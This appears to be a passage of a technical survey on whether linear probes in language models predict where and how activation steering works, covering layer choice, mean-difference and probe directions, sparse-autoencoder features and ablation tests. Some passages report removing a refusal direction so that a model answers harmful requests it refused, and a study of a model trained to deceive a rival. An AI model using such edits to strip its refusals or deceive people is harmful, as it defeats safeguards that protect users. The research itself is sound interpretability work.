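| Model and trait | Vector | Rank correlation | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | mean difference | 0.00 | 9 | 23 |
| Whisper, sex | probe weights | −0.29 | | |
| HuBERT, age | mean difference | 0.64 | 13 | 12 |
| HuBERT, age (second dataset) | probe weights | 0.51 | | |

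The correlation of −0.29 could easily be due to chance, but the two positive correlations are unlikely to be. For age in HuBERT, the probe would have been a good guide to which layer to edit.

The edits had such small effects that the ranking of the layers may be mostly noise. Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 of their more interesting settings, and none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Only nine showed an improvement clearly distinguishable from zero.

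Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. For an ordinary correlation, the standard formula is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in each measure that is not noise. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8, that 90% of the variation in probe accuracy is real, and that only 20% of the variation in steering effects is. The observed correlation would then be about 0.34. The modest correlations in the emotion study may be too low for the same reason.

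The probes also detect traits such as a speaker's gender rather than how well the model transcribes speech, so shifting a recording towards "female" may not reduce errors. In one Wav2Vec2 test, a probe at the layer after an edit at layer 4 classed almost 100% of male speakers as female, up from 8% without the edit. Later layers largely undid the shift, and the error rate rose slightly, from 36.8% to 36.9%.

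### Where late layers steer best

Billa reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the emotion and agent studies. The experiments used prompts that call for a single word, such as "Paris is the capital of" or "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The main model was Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Billa applied the logit lens to each layer and measured its lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the right answer ranked first.

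For the edit, Billa picked one answer in each task, such as "November", and computed the mean difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Adding this vector to the other prompts should make the model more likely to write "November". Billa measured success by how much that word's probability as the next token rose.

Lens accuracy was zero in the first 16 layers for all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of the edits followed a similar curve. The rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.72 to 0.87 in Gemma, and Billa reports 0.63 to 0.92 for all the models tested. Edits did almost nothing at the middle layer, where many researchers steer by default.

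The next table compares ways of choosing a layer. It gives the rise in the chosen word's probability, in percentage points:

| Task | Best of all layers | Highest lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Word forms and opposites | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | not tested |
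| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | not tested |

Among all layers except the last, the lens identified the best one to edit, or one almost as good, in every task. If the last layer were included, the lens would select it for geography, even though the edit there achieved only 0.1% of the best gain.

Much of the lens's success comes from pointing to late layers. Always editing at the second-to-last layer, without measuring anything, achieved between 79% and 100% of the best gain. Depth also explains part of the correlations, because lens accuracy and steering effects are both close to zero through most of the model. After adjusting for depth, Billa still found a correlation of 0.51 across the five tasks, so the lens provides some further information about where to edit.

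The trained probes did worse. Their accuracy was above 93% at every layer, so it differed little between layers. Editing at the layer where they were most accurate achieved 1% of the best gain for sequences, 40% for geography and 87% for arithmetic.

High accuracy may also have been easy to reach. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had "November" as the answer. If the task was to separate these 10 from the rest, as Billa's description suggests, a classifier that always chose "other" would be right 98% of the time. The same classifier would score only 0.5 on AUROC, which is chance level, so AUROC would have been a fairer test of trained probes.

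### Why the logit lens can predict an edit's effect

Billa's explanation is that steering a single word depends on what the output matrix does with the added vector. If v is the vector, then roughly

logits(h + v) ≈ logits(h) + logits(v).

Suppose a model can choose only between "London" and "Paris", with logits of 4 and 2, so "Paris" has a probability of 12%. If v lowers the logit of "London" by 1 and raises that of "Paris" by 3, the logits become 3 and 5, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 88%. The closer an edit is to the output, the fewer layers are left to change this direct effect.

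A trained probe can succeed without any such connection to the output. It may use information about the answer that W_U does not turn into the right word, in which case adding a mean difference at that layer has little direct effect. In the sequence task, a small neural network could recover the answer for 91% of prompts at layer 5, while the logit lens recovered none until layer 18.

Improving the lens can therefore make it a worse guide to where to edit. The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer, which makes answers detectable two to five layers earlier. When Billa used it to choose where to edit, the edits achieved 8% of the best gain for analogies and 47% for sequences, and had a slightly negative effect on arithmetic. The tuned lens led to a better choice than the ordinary lens only for geography, and only because the choices for the ordinary lens included the last layer.

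The logit lens can also find the right word in a layer where steering fails. In a task about odd and even numbers, lens accuracy reached 0.27, but steering raised the chosen word's probability by less than one percentage point. The mean-difference vector barely promoted that word, and it promoted at least 13,000 other tokens more strongly.

For refusals, an ordinary direction worked well for both reading and steering. In a small version of Llama with 16 layers, Billa measured how well a refusal direction separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones. Across the layers tested, this separation correlated at 0.945 with how much steering changed the model's tendency to comply. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 made the model answer harmful requests it had refused, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Billa steered at only eight layers, and both measures increased with depth,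 so the correlation may not help much in choosing among the later layers.

### One word or a longer text

The emotion study and Billa's study conflict most clearly in their logit lens results. In the emotion study, edits to Qwen2.5-Omni worked best a few layers before the lens showed the emotion word. In Billa's study, edits to Gemma worked only at layers where the lens had already begun to show the right answer.

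The difference in outcomes could account for this. An edit only has to raise one logit to make "November" the next word, and a vector near the output can do that directly. A joyful text of 80 tokens needs different words in different sentences, but a vector added after the last layer favors the same words at every step, whether or not they fit. An edit in a middle layer passes through later layers, which can adapt its effect to the sentence. It also changes keys and values that later tokens use. An agent that has to drop one action and carry on with another faces a similar problem.

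This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies measured both outcomes in the same model. They also used edits of different sizes. Wang and colleagues made each edit a fixed share of the activation's length, whereas Billa added the mean difference without rescaling it. Distances between groups can grow greatly with depth, as they did in the agent study, so Billa's late edits may have worked better partly because they were larger.

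### An edit after the last layer

A late edit can also redirect a long text, provided that a single word determines how the text continues. Zhang and colleagues tried their one-time safety edit at five layers of the 8B reasoning model, always at the third token and with a separate vector for each layer:

| Edited layer | Safe outputs, StrongREJECT | Safe outputs, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.1% |
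| 9 | 82.1% | 75.6% |
| 17 | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| 20 | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| 32 | 79.1% | 74.7% |

All five edits gained 50 to 55 points on StrongREJECT. The test used one seed, and the difference between any two edited rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the results give no reason to prefer one layer over another.

The layers may still differ in how much an edit of a given size changes the output. Zhang and colleagues did not match the lengths of the vectors, and the edits may all have been strong enough to reach the maximum effect. At layer 20, increasing the vector from half its usual length to double raised the safe rate only from 76.6% to 79.7%. Weaker edits of equal length would better test which layer is easiest to steer.

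The choice of layer also made little difference to reading at this token. In the probe experiment on stored texts, the best of 19 layers reached an AUROC of 0.911, compared with an average of 0.886. For edits to this model, token position matters far more than layer, at least at full strength.

Layer 32 is the model's last layer, since Zhang and colleagues number its 32 layers from one. Adding a vector to that layer's output changes no stored keys or values, so the whole 52-point gain at layer 32 must come from the vector's effect on the choice of the next token. If they had added the vector to the layer's input instead, it could have changed only that layer's keys and values.

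The experiment that separated the changed word from the stored activations covered only layer 20. The result at layer 32 supports the same conclusion without forcing the model to use any particular word. It also suggests why the layer matters so little. Any layer would work if a vector there can make the model write "the" instead of "I". This resembles Billa's task of promoting a single word, except that in this model the word leads to a refusal hundreds of tokens long.

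This result conflicts with the formula from the emotion study, which always gives the last layer an effect of zero. The failure at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni may therefore have come partly from the vector. Wang and colleagues built it by averaging activations over whole examples the model read, and never trained it to change what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to make safe continuations more likely, and at the last layer such training can only work by changing the model's next-word prediction.

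## Why can the direction that detects best be a poor direction to push along?

Even at a single layer and token, the best direction for a probe can differ from the best direction for an edit. A probe improves when it subtracts noise, so it gives weight to components of the activation that don't differ between the classes. If a researcher adds a vector along the probe's weights, part of the vector's length goes into these components. In three models tested by Sadeghi and Becker, the best probe direction for truthfulness steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference between the class means, at the same level of side effects.

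### A detector that cancels noise

Suppose an activation has two components, h₁ and h₂. On average, h₁ is one unit higher in harmful cases than in harmless ones, while h₂ has the same average in both, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, each component has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so when h₁ is unusually high for its class, h₂ usually is too.

A probe that used only h₂ would be guessing. But h₂ is useful alongside h₁, because it shows how much of h₁ is noise. The score h₁ − 0.9h₂ keeps the one-unit difference between the classes and cuts the noise variance from 1 to

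1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

More generally, suppose that both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. The AUROC of a probe with weights w is then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

Here d is the distance between the two average scores in units of the noise, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, called the Fisher discriminant, maximize d. In the example, these weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), a direction about 42° from Δμ.

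| Direction | d | AUROC | Change in h₁ from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Best detector, (1, −0.9) | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

If the later layers use only h₁, a push along the best detector has 74% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ, because part of the push lowers h₂, which doesn't affect the output.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose the model stores h₂ at a tenth of the scale, so that its standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1. The best detector then needs ten times the weight on h₂ and becomes (1, −9). Its AUROC is still 0.95, but it now points 84° away from Δμ, and a push of length 1 along it changes h₁ by only 0.11.

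### When the detector would be the better push

These figures depend on how the later layers use the activation. If those layers also compute h₁ − 0.9h₂ to remove the noise, a push of length 1 along the best detector changes their result by 1.35, while a push of the same length along Δμ changes it by 1. The best detector would then also be the best direction for steering.

There is still a reason to expect the mean difference to work well. Under the bell-curve assumption, adding Δμ to the harmless activations gives them the same distribution as the harmful ones, so the later layers receive vectors of a kind they normally process. Pushing along the detector instead raises h₁ while lowering h₂, which produces combinations that are rare in ordinary text because the two usually rise and fall together.

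That argument covers only the edited activation. Unedited activations elsewhere in the text can still affect later tokens, and real activations don't follow bell curves exactly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether Δμ steers better.

### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers use linear classifiers to combine signals from many sensors. In a 2014 paper on interpreting these classifiers, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the sensors, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. A sensor that picks up only interference has a pattern entry of zero, but it can have a large filter weight because subtracting its reading removes interference from the other readings.

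For a filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations with both classes pooled. Sadeghi and Becker apply this to the best detector:

Σₕ(Σ⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

Here π is the share of positive cases. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the best detector's pattern points along the mean difference, Δμ. In the two-component example with equally large classes, Σₕ has the rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which points along Δμ.

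### Earlier comparisons

Li and colleagues found in 2023 that pushing along the mean difference made a model more truthful than pushing along the probe's weights did. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a similar result from Marks and Tegmark (2024), who edited activations to change whether a model treated a statement as true. The mean difference had the largest effect, but as a classifier it did worse than a trained probe in the 7B version of Llama 2 and about as well in the 13B and 70B versions.

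Wu and colleagues made a much broader comparison in AXBENCH, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. These are the averages over both models and two layers in each:

| Direction | AUROC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering, so AUROC would not have helped in choosing between them. The third row shows that one vector can be good at both tasks. Wu and colleagues trained it jointly to detect the concept and to make text containing the concept more likely. It still steered less well than asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

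Bajwa and Poesio found a case where the mean difference did not steer best. They tested deception, recognizing high-stakes situations, and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. To measure steering, they mainly asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and recorded how far editing the transcript's activations moved the answer from "no" towards "yes". On unfamiliar data, a trained probe detected deception and high stakes best, while the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, a mean difference detected best, and a probe that had learned how much weight to give each token steered best.

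The training data may explain the exception. The sycophantic and honest replies were nearly identical until the last word or so, but the mean difference used for steering came from averages over the whole reply, which diluted the effect of the few tokens that mattered. The mean difference that detected sycophancy best came from the last token alone, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it.

The result for sycophancy also depends on the measure. When a judge model rated the model's own replies to maths questions, the mean difference was the only direction that made them clearly sycophantic. It raised their sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, at a steering strength that moved the yes-or-no measure the wrong way. But the replies also became much less coherent, scoring 4.2 out of 10 for coherence.

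The way they set the strength of the edits probably favored the mean difference. They scaled each direction so that one step covered the gap between the two classes along that direction. This gap is shorter for a direction at an angle to Δμ, so the push along the probe's weights was shorter. In the two-component example, the step along the best detector would be 0.74 long and would change h₁ by only 0.55.

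### Between the best detector and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects. They also tested a whole range of directions instead of only two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ keeps the full correction for noise and gives a direction suited to detection, while a large λ removes the correction and gives the mean difference. λ had to be positive because activations have thousands of components and the researchers had too few examples to estimate an invertible Σ. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average variance of a component within a class.

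The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model was to give a true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, each prompt was the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the odds of a positive next word against a negative one.

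In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

For sentiment, the order of the directions was the same but the practical gap almost vanished, because the best probe steered 99% to 111% as strongly as Δμ. However, the probe had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table shows how strongly the direction at λ = τ steered, as a share of the effect of Δμ:

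| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, the sentiment gap returned, but the percentages overstate it because λ = τ was no longer the best value for detecting sentiment. In Llama, detection was best at 32τ, and the best steering directions started at 100τ, the next value tested. The probe at 32τ may have steered much better than the 22% in the table.

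The result for truthfulness in Gemma was the opposite. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which reduced the effect of Δμ from 0.56 to 0.19. The effect of the direction at λ = τ also fell, from about 0.36 to 0.25, and was larger than that of Δμ only because the effect of Δμ fell more.

The finding that held up best is that the best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for detection. This was true in all six combinations of model and dataset, with both the original and the matched texts. It was also true in 59 of 60 cases when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama where steering along Δμ didn't make the model more truthful. In four of the 59 cases, the near-best directions for detection and steering overlapped, so the separation was clear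 in 55. The 60 cases share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent.

In the original sentiment tests, a direction between the two ends was 27% to 56% better for steering than the mean difference, measured on data the researchers hadn't used to choose that direction. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

The geometry of the two-component example explains much of the truthfulness gap. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ affects the answer. Then the effect of another direction, relative to that of Δμ, is its cosine with Δμ multiplied by how much harder the researcher can push along it before reaching the same side effect. At λ = τ, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. This predicts a relative effect of 38% in Llama and 33% in Qwen, somewhat above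 the measured 21% and 25%. It predicts 33% in Gemma, about half the measured 64%, so other parts of the push must have mattered there.

In Gemma, a poor detector could also steer the model. The mean difference vector had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it still changed the output. Sadeghi and Becker found that much of the vector's length lay in directions that neither detected the concept nor steered the model.

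### Why a probe and a push transfer differently

A push is a change in the activation, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. The two therefore need different treatment when a researcher carries them from one model to another. Suppose that a matrix M approximately converts activations of model A into those of model B, and a matrix N converts them back. A push v in model A becomes Mv in model B. For a probe w, the researcher converts B's activation back to A and applies the probe there:

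w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B.

The probe's weights in model B are therefore Nᵀw, not Mw. Sadeghi and Becker tested both formulas on truthfulness probes carried into Gemma from the other two models. Probes converted with Nᵀw kept 88% to 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe. Those converted with Mw, the formula for pushes, kept only 10%.

### Perfect detection of invented entities

In some cases, even the mean difference steers the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places, people and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

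The researchers built two directions for detecting invented entities. One was the mean difference between activations for invented and real entities. The other came from the output matrix, where each row is the direction that makes a particular token more likely. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The". Both directions detected invented entities almost perfectly, although they were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.11).

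They built a refusal direction from the output matrix in the same way, with words such as "cannot" on one side and words such as "Yes" on the other. They then compared it with both detection directions:

| Detection direction | Cosine with the refusal direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.06 | Fewer refusals, more made-up answers |
| Cautious minus confident words | 0.12 | Made-up answers fall from about 70% to about 40% |

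Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A cosine of 0.12 is larger, but it still means an angle of 83°. Some of the similarity may come from the choice of words, because both word-based directions promote "I" and oppose "The".

By contrast, the researchers could use one direction both to detect and to change the format of the model's answers. When asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting the output matrix's row for the marker from its row for an opening brace. This direction separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

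Galeone and colleagues found that a high cosine between a detector and a steering direction does not mean that a behaviour is easy to steer. For format, the cosine was 1 only because they had used the same vector for both detection and steering. A mean difference built from wrapped and unwrapped answers was nearly perpendicular to that vector, even though format was easy to steer. The cosine also did not predict how models behave without an edit. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared, but Gemma 2 2B usually made up answers about invented entities, while Llama 3.2 1B always refused.

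The cosine also depends on the scale of the coordinates. In the rescaled example, storing h₂ on a smaller scale increased the angle between the best detector and Δμ from 42° to 84°, without changing what a probe could detect.

Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of about 0.7. This check separates their two behaviours, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

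They also tried to combine detection and refusal in one vector, by rotating the word-based detection direction d by 15° towards refusal:

v = cos(15°) d + sin(15°) r = 0.97d + 0.26r.

Here r is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to d, scaled to length 1. On a new set of questions, adding v raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

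The edit clearly worked, but the rotation may have contributed little. The researchers didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced refusals in 85% of cases and the rotated one in 90%, a difference of one answer. Rotating all the way to r produced refusals in 80%.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

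A mean difference captures whatever differs between two groups, which may include more than the label describes. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector a to the activation, and that a decision to refuse adds a vector b. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is

a + (0.9 − 0.1)b = a + 0.8b.

Adding this vector could make the model refuse even if a had no effect on refusals, because the vector includes most of b. For invented entities, the mean difference would contain much less of b, since Gemma 2 2B refused at most about 30% of those questions. If a vector for "unfamiliar name" mainly leads this model to make something up, adding it would cause more made-up answers. That would explain why the mean difference steered the wrong way, but nobody has tested this.

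To separate a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal, researchers need requests where the two don't go together, such as harmless requests that the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) found distinct directions for the two. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. In some cases, a model refused a request even though its activations represented the request as harmless.

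An edit can therefore make a model refuse without changing what the model represents about the request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows this by adding the refusal direction on harmless instructions, which led models to decline requests such as listing three health benefits of yoga. A safeguard's detector would naturally be built from examples labeled by whether the request is harmful, but the edit may need examples labeled by whether the model refuses.

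The two directions also tend to come from different tokens. *HARC* (2026) reports that earlier work took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. It also found that the angle between them changes with depth and that they differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The angle alone doesn't show where an edit along the harmfulness direction would fail, for the same reasons that the cosine failed as a test for invented entities.

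*SafeDepth* (2026) provides further evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, before the model's response was settled. Whether the model refused still depended on later layers.

### Features that respond to input and features that change output

Sparse autoencoders have separate directions for reading and writing by design. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation down into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For each feature i, it computes

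aᵢ = σ(eᵢ·h + cᵢ),

where σ sets weak responses to zero and cᵢ is a constant. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the vectors aᵢdᵢ and another constant. The vector eᵢ detects the feature, and dᵢ is the vector a researcher adds to steer with it.

Researchers often choose a feature for steering by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested this practice in Gemma 2 with two scores, both of which use the 20 tokens that dᵢ promotes most according to the logit lens.

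- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.
- The output score measures how likely the best-ranked of the 20 becomes when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while the last third showed the opposite pattern. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it did nothing useful at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. It promoted words for hair, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

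Dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled the average number of intended words in 20 generated tokens, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

AXBENCH is a more independent test because a judge model rates the answers. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower scores published by Wu and colleagues. Compared with their own run without the filter, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times as high). These averages also leave out the concepts whose features the filter removed. The output score therefore helps to find features that steer well, but not for every concept.

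Choosing features by how well they detect a concept doesn't fix poor steering. When Wu and colleagues selected the feature with the highest AUROC for each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. But features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe often steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, so a probe's direction can still help to find features worth testing for steering.

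Sometimes none of the usual ways of choosing a direction works. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways to make a model answer correctly more often, including pushing along a probe's weights, a mean difference and vectors trained directly for the task. All seven changed the outputs, but none consistently improved accuracy on new questions. One method raised its score during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

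## Does a failed edit show that the model does not use what the probe reads?

A failed edit shows only that a particular vector, applied at a particular site and strength, had no detectable effect on the chosen outcome. The model may still use the information the probe reads, through a direction or component that the edit didn't change.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports many such failures. Probes detected the answer almost perfectly at 48 combinations of model size and training stage, but steering along the probe's direction clearly helped in only one. Xun concludes that the later layers make less and less use of what the probe reads. That may be true, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

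### Explanations for a failed edit

| Explanation | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The probe detects a mere correlate, such as a word in the prompt | Train probes on random labels and on an untrained model, and test cases where the correlate and the label disagree |
| The direction is wrong | Train a vector for the outcome at the same site, or swap in the whole activation from another run |
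| The edit is too small | Raise the strength in steps, measured against the natural gap between the classes |
| Later layers undo the edit | Run probes on the layers after the edit, and edit several layers at once |
| Other components carry the same information | Edit or delete several components together |
| The outcome measure is too coarse | Measure token probabilities as well as finished text, and include an edit that is known to work |

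If a researcher can rule out all of these, the remaining explanation is that the model holds the information but doesn't use it for this output.

It also helps to check that the edit affects the output. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, where seven kinds of edit failed to improve accuracy, an edit of strength zero reproduced the original text exactly. The effect of a nonzero edit grew with its strength and lasted about 32 tokens. Faulty code or a negligible edit therefore can't explain those failures.

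### Random labels and labels that coincide

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows what a model represents or only what the probe has learned. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

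| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The neural network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network could memorize almost any set of tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

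The control works because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a looser version that assigns random labels to inputs. If the inputs are whole texts and the test texts are new, a probe has nothing useful to memorize and should score about 0.5 on AUROC. This version can expose leaks between training and test data, but not a surface cue that correlates with the real label.

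*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that even the original control is unlike a real language task, because the best solution is to memorize every word. Neither version of the control tests whether the model uses the information.

Random labels also can't show which of two real properties a probe detects if the two always occur together. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either.

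In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model faced a rival. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of case reached 1.000, so the model still represented the true bit. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, but the experiment still shows that a probe can pass every test on one kind of case and track something else on another.

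### Removing information and seeing what breaks

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses a property by removing information about it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property and projected the probe's directions out of the activations. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

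If BERT needs the property to predict words, removing it should make those predictions worse. Removing any directions does some damage, so the experiment also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
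|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing information about part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could detect it with accuracy far above the 59% achieved by guessing. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random removal did nearly as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

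Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm at BERT's last layer, but the model could have used that information earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict and removed the same information at middle layers, accuracy fell somewhat. So a model can use a property at some layers even if removing it at the tested layer does no harm.

Damage to the model's performance can be misleading too, because the removed directions may also contain related properties. To check this, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech.

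The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so those layers had largely recovered it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated projections with two methods designed to remove the target information more precisely.

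### Adding, deleting and swapping

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and deleting it tests whether it is necessary. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both tests on a direction for the language a model writes in, along with random vectors of the same length. The deletion is

h → h − (u·(h − μ))u,

where u is the direction with length 1 and μ is an average activation. This sets the component along u to its average and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

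The two tests can disagree even when the model uses the component. Suppose a model has components a and b, which are both high for harmful requests and both low for harmless ones:

| How the model decides | Adding a to a harmless request | Deleting a from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses if a or b is high | It now refuses | No effect, because b is still high |
| It refuses only if a and b are both high | No effect, because b is still low | It stops refusing |

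Both tests can also fail together. Suppose the model refuses when at least two of three components are high. Lowering one component when all three are high won't stop the refusal, and raising one when all three are low won't cause it, even though the model uses all three.

Activation swapping does not require the researcher to choose a direction. The researcher runs the model on two matched prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. The model itself produced the new value, so the value is neither too small nor unnatural on its own. If swapping the whole activation changes nothing, the differences between the two activations have no net effect at that site for that pair of prompts. Single directions could still matter if their effects cancel in the full swap, and copies of the information elsewhere in the model could matter too.

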